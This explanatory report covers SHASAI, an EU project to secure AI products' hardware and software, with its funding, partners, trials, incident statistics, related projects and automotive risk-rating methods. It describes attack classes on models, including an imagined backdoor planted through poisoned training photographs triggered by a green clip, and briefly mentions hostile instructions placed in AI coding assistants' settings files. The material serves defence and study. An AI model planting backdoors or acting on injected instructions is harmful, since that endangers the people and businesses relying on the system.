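# SHASAI, the EU project to secure the hardware and software of AI systems

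## What SHASAI is and who pays for it

SHASAI (Secure Hardware and Software for AI systems) is a European project that aims to make products containing artificial intelligence harder to attack. Sixteen organisations from five countries take part, coordinated by IKERLAN, a research centre in the Basque town of Mondragón. The European Union pays for most of the work through Horizon Europe, its main programme for research and innovation. Work began on 1 November 2025 and should end in April 2029. The consortium announced the project on 5 January 2026.

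The partners want to cover a product's whole life, from first assessing its risks to detecting attacks while customers use it. They plan to test their methods on a food-cutting machine, an eye-controlled communication aid, and a remotely driven delivery vehicle. Almost all the public information about the project so far describes plans.

### Basic terms

An *AI system* is a product or service that contains at least one trained model, together with the software, hardware and data it runs on. In a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it, for example, the system includes the camera, the chip, the unlocking software and the stored data about the owner's face, and an attacker can target any of them.

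The *model* is the trained part, a set of numbers called weights that turns inputs into outputs. In the phone, it takes a camera image and outputs a score for how well the face matches the owner's.

*Training* sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. An email provider trains a spam filter this way on messages that users have marked as junk. Nobody writes down the rule that the filter follows. RISE's *AI is reshaping cybersecurity and the threat landscape*, an article from a Swedish research institute, lists this kind of opaque decision logic among the reasons AI systems fail and leak differently from traditional software.

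A system's *lifecycle* is the series of stages it passes through. SHASAI divides it into five: requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and operation. For the spam filter, the provider first decides what the filter must catch and how bad it would be to lose a genuine message (requirements). The provider then chooses where the filter will run and what data it may access (design), builds and trains it (implementation), tests it on messages not used in training (evaluation), and runs it on live mail (operation).

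The table below lists seven classes of attack on AI systems. The first five concern the model and its data, and the last two concern the electronics that run the model.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend | Spammers open email accounts and mark their own adverts as "not junk", and the next version of the filter lets the adverts through |
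| Backdoor | Hides behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger | A door camera recognises staff correctly but also opens for anyone wearing one particular pair of patterned glasses |
| Evasion attack | Changes an input, often slightly, so that a working model gets it wrong | Stickers on a stop sign lead a car's camera to read it as a speed limit |
| Model extraction | Copies a model by querying it or by measuring the device that runs it | A rival sends a paid translation service a million sentences and trains its own model on the answers |
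| Inference attack | Learns private facts about the training data from the model's behaviour | A snoop types half a sentence on a phone keyboard, and it suggests a stranger's home address that it picked up in training |
| Side-channel attack | Reads information that a device leaks through power use, timing or electromagnetic emission | A burglar watches an electricity meter to learn when a house is empty |
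| Fault injection | Disturbs a chip or its memory so that it computes or stores something wrong | Someone jolts a vending machine at the right moment and it drops a snack without payment |

The classes of attack overlap. Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, and a side channel is one way to extract a model. A poisoner has to reach the data before or during training, possibly years before anyone buys the product, whereas evasion, extraction and inference attacks work on a finished model. Side-channel attacks and fault injection usually require the attacker to get close to the device, which is hard in a guarded data centre and much easier in a factory hall, a private home or a parked vehicle. Those last three are roughly the settings of SHASAI's three trials.

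### What the project promises at each stage

The consortium's summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of EU-funded research, is the fullest public statement of the plan. In about a page, the consortium makes at least one promise for each of the five stages.

At the requirements stage, SHASAI promises an "enhanced risk assessment methodology for secure and safe AI". A risk assessment sets out, before development begins, what an attacker might want from the system, how they could get it and how much harm would follow. The summary doesn't identify which existing method the partners intend to enhance.

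The partners will propose design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems, for both software and hardware. One such pattern might keep an AI model's weights in a part of the chip that ordinary applications cannot read.

Implementation has the longest list. The tools for this stage are to:

- analyse weaknesses in the software and hardware components that a developer takes from others;
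- detect poisoned data, and backdoors in pretrained models (models that someone else has trained and the developer adapts);
- scan the system's software for vulnerabilities;
- harden the hardware platform, which means making the chips and boards more resistant to tampering;
- protect intellectual property, which for an AI product includes stopping rivals from copying the model.

At the evaluation stage, SHASAI offers a virtual testing platform with automated suites of attacks and defences. The tests are meant to cover threats to both the model and the infrastructure around it. Because the platform is virtual, testers can attack a simulated vehicle without putting pedestrians at risk.

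Once the system is in operation, security services that themselves use AI are meant to monitor it continuously, detect anomalies and respond to attacks. CORDIS lists two means of response, an AI firewall and attestation. The firewall inspects what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what looks hostile. Attestation is signed evidence from a device about which software, and possibly which model, it is running. The stated purpose of this stage is to keep the system working (availability) and unaltered (integrity). The plan addresses confidentiality, the other traditional goal of computer security, mainly by protecting intellectual property during implementation.

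This is a wide programme for 16 partners and three and a half years. Several of the items, such as finding backdoors in a model that someone else has trained, are research fields in their own right. The summary also sets no targets that an outsider could check, such as a detection rate that a tool should reach, a list of attacks that the test suites must contain, or an existing product that the new tools should beat. The full grant agreement probably contains more detail, since applicants had up to 50 pages for the technical description of a proposal. From the public text alone, it would be hard to say in 2029 whether the project had met its aims.

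### The three demonstration systems

Innovation projects like this usually have to demonstrate their tools on real products. CORDIS describes each of SHASAI's trials in one line, and the descriptions below add only what can be inferred from the type of product.

The first trial is on food-cutting machines in the agrifood industry. A model would typically use camera or scanner data on each piece of food to help decide where the blade should go. A wrong output can waste food, and it can also injure someone if the same software affects when the blade moves.

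*The eye-tracking communication aid.* The second system is for people who cannot rely on speech, a field called augmentative and alternative communication. Cameras follow the user's eyes, and software turns gaze direction into choices on a screen, so the user can pick words or run a computer without hands or voice. For some users the device may be the main way to communicate, so an attack that only switches it off can still do serious harm.

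The third is a remotely driven delivery vehicle for the "last mile", the final leg from a local depot to the customer's door. A human operator elsewhere drives it over a network connection, relying on data from its sensors. The vehicle, the operator's station and the link between them therefore all need protection.

SHASAI's second trial will use an eye tracker, but the CORDIS summary does not name its maker. One commercial example is Hiru, from the Spanish company Irisbond. *Eduardo Jauregui* (2024), a speaker profile from the disability-rights initiative Zero Project, describes how people with conditions such as cerebral palsy use Hiru at school and at work. It had more than 7,000 users worldwide in 2022. According to a companion Zero Project entry, its AI-based software captures eye movements and converts them into actions in Windows or on an iPad.

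The consortium argues that the differences between the three products will make its solutions easier to apply to other products. The three differ considerably in who uses them, where they are used and what a failure would cause. But all are physical devices that sense their surroundings and act on what they sense, and none is a purely online service such as a chatbot, so the trials will provide more evidence about physical devices than about AI in general.

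### The partners

CORDIS lists the coordinator and 15 participants by location. The right-hand column of the table counts those that described themselves as small or medium-sized enterprises when the parties signed the grant agreement. The EU defines these as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover.

| Country | Partners | Places | Small or medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 5 | Mondragón (three, including the coordinator), Barcelona, Gipuzkoa | 1 |
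| Germany | 4 | Heidelberg, Neubiberg, Hamburg, Oldenburg | 0 |
| Italy | 3 | Colleretto Giacosa, Padua, Misiliscemi | 3 |
| Netherlands | 2 | Delft, Nijmegen | 1 |
| Türkiye | 2 | Düzce, Istanbul | 2 |

Four of the 16 partners, including the coordinator, have addresses in the Basque province of Gipuzkoa, three of them in Mondragón. Small firms make up close to half of the consortium, which fits the project's aim of selling some of what it develops.

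Two universities confirm on their own websites that they are part of the project. *SHASAI*, a page from Radboud University in Nijmegen, lists Stjepan Picek as the contact and describes work on both the hardware and software layers. Mondragon University's *Secure Hardware and Software for AI systems* gives the grant number as 101225866. A third partner is very probably the European Science Communication Institute, a non-profit that helps research projects reach the public and that issued SHASAI's press release. The institute's entry in the directory of EFFRA, an industry association, is titled *European Science Communication Institute (ESCI) gGmbH* and gives an Oldenburg address with the same postcode as the project's Oldenburg participant.

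Türkiye is outside the EU, but its organisations can receive Horizon Europe money. The call required at least one partner in a member state and two more in other member states or in countries associated with the programme. SHASAI comfortably exceeds this minimum, although its EU partners come from only four of the 27 member states.

### The call and the money

Horizon Europe awards most of its money through calls, each with one or more topics that describe the work the Commission wants. SHASAI won its grant under topic HORIZON-CL3-2024-CS-01-01, part of the programme's cybersecurity section. In the official topic text, CORDIS's *Approaches and tools for security in software and hardware development and assessment*, the Commission argues that developers put fast deployment ahead of security, which makes software vulnerable. It also says the EU should be able to verify and audit the software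 and hardware used in Europe, much of which comes from elsewhere. It adds that because software changes with every update, developers need ways to assess security continuously rather than once.

Protecting AI systems is nowhere among the topic's stated aims. NKCS, a German government contact point for cybersecurity funding, reproduces the five outcomes that the Commission expected:

- better security engineering and resilient design;
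- better access to testing in virtual, closed environments;
- systematic and, where possible, automated study of vulnerabilities;
- trustworthy hardware and software that can be certified;
- security services based on AI, such as intrusion detection.

AI appears only in the last of these, as a tool for defenders. The call covers software and hardware in general, and SHASAI applied it to products that contain an AI model. The project still fits the call closely. Its virtual testing platform addresses the second outcome, its vulnerability scanning the third, and its monitoring in operation the fifth, which helps explain why the plan is so broad.

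The call opened on 27 June 2024 and closed on 20 November. It drew 152 proposals, 103 of them for this topic, according to DevelopmentAid (2022), a tender database whose page on the topic includes later updates from the Commission. FFG's *Liste geförderter Projekte HEU und DEP* (2025), a list of projects from the Austrian research funding agency, shows that six of them won, which makes the success rate for the topic just under 6 percent.

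The topic had a budget of 32 million euros, and the Commission expected to contribute between 4 and 6 million to each project, according to the call's page on EuroAccess, a guide to EU grants. Split evenly among six winners, the budget comes to about 5.3 million each. Systematic Paris-Region, a French technology cluster, instead gives a total of 37 million for six projects, without explaining the difference. That total would put the average at about 6.2 million, slightly above the expected range.

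SHASAI's own grant is unconfirmed, and the best guide to it is the range of 4 to 6 million euros. SECASSURED, a three-year project on continuous security assurance funded under the same topic, receives 6 million euros, according to the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. SHASAI's partners may have asked for less.

The grant is for an *Innovation Action*, Horizon Europe's label for projects that turn existing knowledge into new or improved products and services through prototypes, tests, demonstrations and pilots. Research and Innovation Actions leave more room for establishing new knowledge. Spanish briefing slides from Horizonte Europa describe the security part of the programme as close to the market, with projects that move from technology readiness level 5 to level 8. The scale runs from 1, where someone has observed a basic principle, to 9, where a system works in its intended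 setting. Level 5 means that a technology has been shown to work in a realistic environment, and level 8 that a complete system has passed its tests. These levels describe the programme and do not bind SHASAI, but they suggest that the project aims for tools companies could use soon after it ends.

Companies also get a smaller share of their costs covered under an Innovation Action than under a Research and Innovation Action. EuroAccess gives the funding rate as 70 percent, or 100 percent for non-profit organisations. A company with a budget of 500,000 euros for its share of the work can get at most 350,000 from the EU and has to find the other 150,000 itself, while a non-profit university with the same budget can get the full amount. The reasoning is that a firm that expects to profit from the result should carry part of the cost. This matters particularly for SHASAI's seven small firms,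 which need to earn back what they put in.

The Commission funds SHASAI through a lump-sum grant. In an ordinary EU grant, partners report what they have spent and the Commission reimburses a share. Under a lump-sum grant, applicants estimate their costs in the proposal, and the funding rate is applied to that estimate to fix the amount before work starts. The Commission then pays for agreed packages of work once the consortium has completed them, whatever they actually cost. This saves the partners a good deal of bookkeeping, but they bear the risk of overruns. They can be paid in full for a tool that later turns out to detect few attacks, provided they built and tested it as agreed.

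### Errors and conflicting dates

On 13 January 2026, eight days after the announcement, the news site GCN published *EU launches SHASAI initiative to harden artificial intelligence systems against new risks* (Kyle L., 2026). The article is wrong on several points, and readers who search for the project may well find it.

SHASAI stands for Secure Hardware and Software for AI systems, as Mondragon University records it, but the article expands the acronym as "Securing and Hardening AI Systems Against Intrusions". The article also puts the initial funding at 50 million euros. That is more than the budget for all six projects under the topic, by either published total, and more than eight times the most the Commission expected to give any one of them. The project's partners come from four EU member states and Türkiye, but the article says the participating universities and companies are spread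 across every member state.

Other statements in the article go beyond the official summary. Kyle L. calls open-source tools the project's ultimate goal, but the consortium speaks of "sharing and commercializing" its methods and tools, so customers may have to pay for some of them. The article says that SHASAI aims for a global standard for AI security, while the summary claims only that the work is in line with EU laws such as the AI Act. The article never mentions hardware, which comes first in the project's full name and is a good part of what sets the project apart.

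The project dates to use are those in the announcement, 1 November 2025 to the end of April 2029, although two partner universities list different ones. Radboud University lists November 2025 to July 2030, which matches the official start but ends 15 months late. Mondragon University lists 1 June 2024 to 31 August 2028, which is 51 months and ends eight months early. Mondragon's start date cannot be right for this grant, because the call for applications opened on 27 June 2024 and closed that November. Neither university explains its dates. Research offices sometimes enter the length of a post or an internal budget instead of that of the grant, which may have happened here.

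### What the project has published

As far as outsiders can tell, SHASAI has produced very little. As of December 2026, brief searches under the project's name had found no research paper, public report or tool, and its CORDIS record listed no results in March 2026. The searches were not exhaustive. Material may appear first on SHASAI's own website, and a partner could have published related work without mentioning the project prominently.

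The lack of published results is not in itself a bad sign. The project had completed 13 of its 42 months by the start of December 2026, and consortia of this size tend to spend their first year on requirements, plans and internal documents. Papers take months to pass review, and results often reach CORDIS only after a project's first formal report to the Commission. But there is no evidence yet about how well any SHASAI tool works. Until the partners release something that others can test, the only evidence on whether such tools can work comes from other researchers, who have been attacking and defending models for years.

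## The argument for securing an AI system over its whole life

SHASAI's coordinator says the project will "move beyond fragmented security solutions". Fragmented presumably means that one tool checks the training data, another filters what goes into the finished model, and nobody looks at what slips between them. The argument for doing better has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack can enter at any stage of an AI system's lifecycle.
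2. A defence at one stage often misses an attack that entered at another.
3. Defences written in software depend on the hardware beneath them.
4. Developers should therefore plan protection across all the stages, and across software and hardware together.

### An imagined attack

Suppose a company that makes food-cutting machines wants a model that finds the best place to cut a fish fillet. To train it, the company needs 50,000 photographs with the right cut marked, and it takes some from a free online collection. An attacker has added 300 photographs to that collection. Each shows a small green clip next to the fish and has the cut marked three centimetres too far to the left. The model learns to place the cut correctly except when a green clip is in view.

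The company notices nothing and sells the machine to a fish processor. A year later the attacker pays a temporary worker there to drop green clips on the conveyor belt, and the machine ruins a day's production. The attacker then offers to explain the fault in return for money.

The company had several chances to stop this:

| Stage | Check | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A risk assessment that treats outside data as a way in | Might lead the company to take its own photographs |
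| Design | A safety circuit, separate from the model, that keeps the blade inside a fixed area | Protects workers' hands but not the fish |
| Implementation | A scan of the company's own code | Finds nothing, because the code is sound |
| Implementation | A search for poisoned photographs, or for a backdoor in the trained model | Could find the tampering, if the method suits this kind of trigger |
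| Evaluation | Accuracy tests on ordinary photographs | The model passes, because no test photograph contains a clip |
| Evaluation | Simulated attacks that look for hidden triggers | Could reveal the backdoor |
| Operation | Attestation of the model | Confirms that the machine runs the approved model, which is the one with the backdoor |
| Operation | Monitoring of where the blade cuts | Could stop the machine after a few bad cuts |

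The code scan, accuracy tests and attestation would let the backdoored model through even if they worked perfectly, because none of them is designed to find tampered data. The risk assessment is probably the cheapest item in the table, and it could have prevented the whole episode. The safety circuit would limit the harm whatever caused the model to fail, so it would also help against unforeseen attacks.

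### What incident records show

Researchers have described attacks on every part of an AI system. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide partly for security staff with no AI background, sorts them into eleven types. The first premise is still slightly too strong, because attackers rarely enter during requirements or design. Instead, they later exploit mistakes that developers make at those stages. Incident records are the best guide to how often attackers use any of these weaknesses, but the records are sparse.

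The latest yearly threat survey from the EU's cybersecurity agency, released in September, covers 2025 (ENISA, 2026). The agency's analysts studied 8,257 incidents, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*. They found most of the incidents in open sources and added anonymised information from member states and partner organisations. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, made up 51.3 percent of the incidents, and unauthorised access made up another 39.5 percent. The headline figures include no count of attacks on AI models, and the survey has no chapter on them. The summary mentions AI as a tool that attackers use.

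The previous edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), is more useful on this point. It draws on 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 and describes attacks on the AI supply chain, in which criminals reportedly spread malicious code through tampered models on hosting sites and through packages for the programming language Python. It also describes a way to insert hostile instructions into the settings files of AI coding assistants, but gives no count for any of these. Boutemeur and colleagues judge from public evidence that people misuse AI tools more often than they attack AI systems directly.

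Records of AI incidents support the same conclusion. A large share of the incidents involve criminals, but mostly criminals who use AI against people. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to categorize incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports that volunteers help to fill. Malicious actors account for 35 percent of all the incidents and 57 percent of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

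The tracker places only 2 percent of incidents before a product's release. That is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because tampering with data may be discovered only when the product fails in use, and a journalist would probably report the failure.

Counts of attacks on AI itself are much lower. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports 26 attack scenarios from 2016 to 2024 in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The paper also reports 254 attacks from a keyword search of the AI Incident Database, but words like "attack" probably also match cases in which attackers used AI as a tool.

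*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a dataset of 500 attacks, also linked to ATLAS. Of these, 53.6 percent target the model, 35.2 percent the data and 11.2 percent the deployed system. This split is weak evidence that attacks come at several stages, because the dataset has about 19 times as many records as the earlier count had scenarios, and it is unclear what the extra records are.

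Attacks make up a larger share of incidents in recent figures on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. The industry analyst AIMultiple lists 104 agent incidents in 2025, 47 of which it classes as security exploits, and 33 in the first five months of 2026, 23 of them exploits. These numbers are small and come from a commercial catalogue, and from the public descriptions, none of SHASAI's trial systems appears to be an agent of this kind.

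Company surveys produce much higher figures. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20 percent of the organisations it surveyed had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13 percent in IBM (2025). According to the legal blog Alston Privacy, all 602 organisations in the 2026 sample had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026. The share among companies in general is therefore almost certainly lower.

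IBM's category is also broad. It includes thefts that could happen to any database, such as someone using a stolen password to copy customer records from a chatbot's database. The headline figure does not separate these from poisoning, evasion attacks or model extraction. IBM also found that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware.

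### Gaps between stages and between layers

The claim that a defence at one stage misses attacks from another rests mainly on how software-testing tools work. CORDIS's *Cybersecurity for AI-Augmented Systems*, the first progress report of an earlier EU project called Sec4AI4Sec, reports that the usual tools fall short on poisoning and adversarial attacks. These tools look for programming errors, either by reading the source code without running it or by running the program and probing it from outside. A backdoor like the one in the fish-cutting model is a pattern in the weights, so it can exist even if every line of the surrounding code is correct. The progress report gives no measurements, but the explanation is convincing.

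The premise is weaker for measures that limit harm late in the chain. A safety circuit works the same way whether the attacker poisoned the data, stole a password or covered the camera. A small firm might reasonably spend most of its security budget on measures like this and much less on searching for backdoors. The argument supports looking at every stage before deciding where to spend the money, but not spending equally on all of them.

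Software depends on hardware almost by definition. A program that checks a model for tampering runs on a chip, and an attacker who can alter the chip's memory can alter the result of the check. A determined attacker with access to the device could therefore get around a software defence, but the sources here don't show how many such attackers there are. CORDIS lists the underlying hardware and software among the things that SHASAI must secure, but gives no evidence on how often attackers target them, and the incident figures above don't separate out hardware attacks.

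### Objections and replies

Most losses may come from ordinary IT weaknesses, in which case poisoning and backdoors are the wrong threats to address first. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, handled nine significant incidents in 2025, and in seven of them the attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability (*Threat Landscape Report 2025*). In July, ENISA (2026) warned that the most capable AI models are shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, in a paper with a chapter headed "Security fundamentals matter more than ever".

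Even breaches of AI systems often involve basic failings. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, adds that the trouble rarely starts with the model. The figures give only limited support for this. In about one in five affected companies, the attackers came in through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service, which leaves most of the entry points unexplained. IBM also gave no figure for access controls at companies without an AI incident. If nearly all of those companies lack good controls too, this weakness cannot explain why some companies had breaches and others did not.

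A related objection comes from within AI security research. Many academic attacks use *gradients*, calculations that show which small changes to an input will shift a model's output the most. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies models that detect network intruders. Real attackers cannot normally see inside such a model, and the paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues that found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. Some attacks would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, others were carried out by academics without malice, and in others the defender could have largely dealt with the attack by existing means outside machine learning.

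Attackers may not need the model's gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could make random changes to a file and keep whichever one best fools the detector. This takes more attempts but doesn't require access to the model's internals.

The records also overrepresent conspicuous attacks. Boutemeur and colleagues note that criminals often announce ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, while reports of espionage campaigns typically appear six months to more than four years later. Someone who tampers with a model has good reason to keep it secret, so such cases could be missing from the records for just as long. This is a reason to be cautious about low counts, but it is not evidence that unrecorded attacks exist.

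SHASAI's plan also includes ordinary security, such as scanning software for vulnerabilities and checking components from other suppliers. The objection is therefore mostly about what to do first, and on that point it is strong. A company that does not yet control who can log in to its AI system should fix that before it buys a backdoor detector. The case for SHASAI's more specialised tools depends more on how much harm an attack on a model could do, in a machine with a blade or a device that someone relies on to speak, than on how often such attacks happen.

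Combining immature tools does not make them mature, and how much layering them helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose five checks each catch half of all attacks. If their failures are independent, together they catch about 97 percent. But if all five look for the same sign, such as training images that stand out from the rest, an attacker who avoids that sign gets past all of them, and the five checks are hardly better than one.

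False alarms add up too. If each of five independent checks wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless inputs, together they flag nearly 10 percent, and staff may start to ignore the checks or switch them off. Sec4AI4Sec's researchers report that AI-based tools for finding and fixing software flaws already raise too many false alarms. They also warn against basing certification on tool outputs that nobody has verified.

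The best reply is that planning across stages can include measures other than detectors. In the fish example, taking the photographs in-house and fitting a safety circuit both reduce the danger without detecting anything. A shared plan can also show that two tools check for the same sign, so one is redundant. None of this makes a weak detector stronger, so SHASAI would have to show that each of its tools works alone before claims about the whole set mean much.

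### SHASAI and five related EU projects

The complaint about fragmentation is fair of products that each cover one stage of the lifecycle, but less fair of earlier research, because several EU projects already aim to cover much of it.

| Project | Main aim | EU funding | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHASAI | Protect AI systems at all five stages, including their hardware | Probably €4–6 million | November 2025 to April 2029 |
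| SECASSURED | Check the security of complex systems continuously, including any AI components | €6 million | 2025 to 2028 |
| Sec4AI4Sec | Test systems with AI components and prepare them for certification; use AI to find and fix software flaws | Unconfirmed | October 2023 to September 2026 |
| cPAID | Defend AI systems from data collection to operation | Unconfirmed | Three years from 2024 |
| CoEvolution | Assess the security of AI models along the supply chain | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
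| AI4CYBER | Use AI to defend critical services against AI-powered attacks | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

cPAID is the closest to SHASAI. Irish Tech News describes a framework for the entire lifecycle, with simulated attacks, monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and defences against poisoning, deceptive inputs and model theft. Its 17 organisations planned five pilots, including drones that look for wildfires, remote medical devices and autonomous ships. SHASAI's partners promise nearly the same things a year or so later. The clearest difference is hardware, since the description of cPAID doesn't mention hardening chips or boards.

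SECASSURED, funded under the same call, also promises virtual environments for automated security tests. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF coordinates its 19 partners from ten countries. According to SINTEF's *SECASSURED*, they will build digital twins, or simulated copies of a system, for use before and after release. The project covers several kinds of component, and AI is only one of them. CORDIS's *Building trust into complex systems* shows that it also covers hardware, but mainly as a component whose risks a developer should identify before building it into a product. Fraunhofer FOKUS lists five trials, in telecommunications, manufacturing, renewable energy, health care and electric-vehicle charging.

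CoEvolution is narrower than SHASAI. According to ICCS's *CoEvolution*, the partners want to give each AI model a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components, and to base security assessments on it. AI4CYBER uses similar vocabulary to SHASAI but has a different purpose. CORDIS's *Combatir los ciberataques con nuevas tecnologías de inteligencia artificial* describes AI-based services that protect energy companies, banks and hospitals, so the project mostly uses AI to defend other systems, and securing the AI itself is secondary.

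Sec4AI4Sec offers the most useful evidence of what a project like this delivers. It was due to end on 30 September 2026, according to Cyberwatching.eu, and its progress report covers the first 15 months, to the end of 2024. By then the researchers had produced:

- a first draft of a framework for assuring the security of AI-based systems, adapted from existing cybersecurity standards;
- a searchable list of attacks on models and on the systems around them;
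- an open-source benchmark for the security of machine-learning models;
- several datasets, including one for improving automatic repairs to software;
- tools that collect data on known vulnerabilities and propose fixes.

This is a respectable list for 15 months, but nearly everything on it helps people assess systems or find ordinary software flaws. It includes no defence that had been shown to work in a running product. The researchers were still designing their trials, which were to cover 5G networks, aviation and third-party software. The descriptions of cPAID, CoEvolution and AI4CYBER cited above give aims and planned trials but no results. It is reasonable to expect a similar set of drafts, lists and datasets from SHASAI by the time it reaches 15 months at the end of January 2027.

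SHASAI could reuse much of the work of other projects. Sec4AI4Sec's list of attacks could be a starting point for its test suites, and CoEvolution's bills of materials could feed its analysis of third-party components. AI4CYBER's coordinator and two of SECASSURED's partners are in Gipuzkoa, as IKERLAN is, so distance is not a major obstacle. If SHASAI's partners build their own versions instead, developers will have another separate set of tools to choose from.

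## Risk assessment and secure design

SHASAI's first two promised outputs are a risk assessment method for the requirements stage and what CORDIS calls "secure and safe design patterns" for the design stage. The partners have not yet published either. The car industry has established methods for risk assessment and secure design, which give a fair idea of what SHASAI could improve.

### Security, safety and risk

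Risk analysts use a few everyday words in a narrow sense. For the delivery vehicle:

- An *asset* is something worth protecting, such as the operator's steering commands.
- A *threat* is a way in which someone could deliberately harm an asset, for example by jamming the radio link that carries the commands.
- A *vulnerability* is a weakness that makes the threat possible, such as a link with no backup channel.
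- A *hazard* is a source of harm that needs no attacker, such as worn brakes.
- *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

*Security* concerns intentional harm, and *safety* concerns unintentional harm. Engineers usually analyse them under different standards, but the same event can concern both. For example, a vehicle's wireless link may fail because someone jams it or because the vehicle drives under a bridge, and the vehicle has to handle the failure either way. The phrase "secure and safe" suggests that SHASAI's partners want to treat security and safety together.

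### A threat analysis step by step

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out the steps of its threat analysis:

1. List the assets, and the property of each that needs protecting. For steering commands, this is mainly that nobody can alter or block them.
2. Describe the threats to each asset.
3. Rate the impact of each threat from negligible to severe, considering safety, money, operation and privacy.
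4. Work out the attack paths, meaning the sequences of actions that would carry out the threat.
5. Rate the ease of each path from very low to high.
6. Combine impact and ease into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for instance) or accept it.

The standard leaves the rating method in step 5 open and offers three examples. In the most detailed one, the analyst adds up points for what an attacker would need:

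| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

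A total of 13 or less means the attack is easy (a "high" rating). Totals of 14 to 19 are medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The other two examples are simpler, but Breier and Hou show that both give the lowest rating to every attack that requires physical access, no matter how weak the product's defences are. That would be a serious flaw for SHASAI, because strangers can walk up to a parked delivery vehicle and factory staff handle a cutting machine every day.

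Analysts still do much of risk assessment by hand. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool that uses language models to map and rate attack paths. Yang and Zhang report that it mapped attack paths better than human experts in six assessment scenarios.

### What a model adds

A model adds new assets to the risk assessment, most obviously its training data, which the attacker tampered with in the fish-cutting example. The analyst therefore has to record where the data came from and who could have changed it. *Building Trust in AI Through a Cyber Risk-Based Approach* (2025), a risk analysis from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, even defines an AI system partly by its training data.

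A model can also fail even when its code has no faults. A pedestrian detector trained mostly on summer photographs may miss someone in a snow-covered coat. A code review would not reveal the problem, and the developer would have to retrain the model to fix it. The car industry has a separate safety standard for each kind of failure. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, including those caused by the limits of sensors and models.

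Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combined a safety analysis and a security analysis of camera-based models in self-driving vehicles. They started from five known limitations of these models and listed hazards and threats for each. They rated nine threats, five as high risk, three as medium and one as low. All five high-risk threats exploit either poor performance in unfamiliar scenes or sensitivity to manipulation.

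Models sometimes produce implausible results, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. In their two analyses, Pavlitska and her colleagues considered these a fairly small safety problem but a larger security one, because an attacker can provoke them on purpose.

The three researchers assigned all the ratings themselves, which they call the key limitation of their work. For instance, they rated poisoning as easy and a misleading sticker on a vehicle as moderately hard. A company that takes all its own training photographs could reasonably rate poisoning as the harder of the two.

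### A worked example: the delivery vehicle

Suppose the operator drives the vehicle over a mobile network, and an onboard model detects pedestrians in the camera image and brakes if the operator overlooks one. An attacker could jam the control link or send false commands over it. An attacker could also carry out an evasion attack by putting up a printed pattern that stops the model from recognising a person standing next to it.

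Jamming a remotely driven vehicle's connection can lead to a rear-end collision if the vehicle brakes when it loses contact. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated this braking using about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of an urban road, each with one vehicle following another. In every scene, the front vehicle braked to a standstill. When the driver behind took two seconds to react, 49 or 73 percent of the scenes ended in a collision, depending on how the researchers modelled that driver. The simulation leaves out how often links fail and how often someone is following closely, so these percentages are not real crash rates. They are still a good reason to rate the impact of jamming as major.

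False commands and a missed pedestrian could both kill someone, so their impact is severe. In this example, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2, 3, 4 or 5 as the ease of attack rises from very low to high, and a major impact gives one point less. All the scores below illustrate the method and are not measurements of SHASAI's vehicle.

| Threat | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Ease | Impact | Risk |
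|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed link | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | High | Major | 4 |
| False commands | 17 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 31 | Very low | Severe | 2 |
| Manipulated image, if the attacker has to develop the pattern | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low | Severe | 3 |
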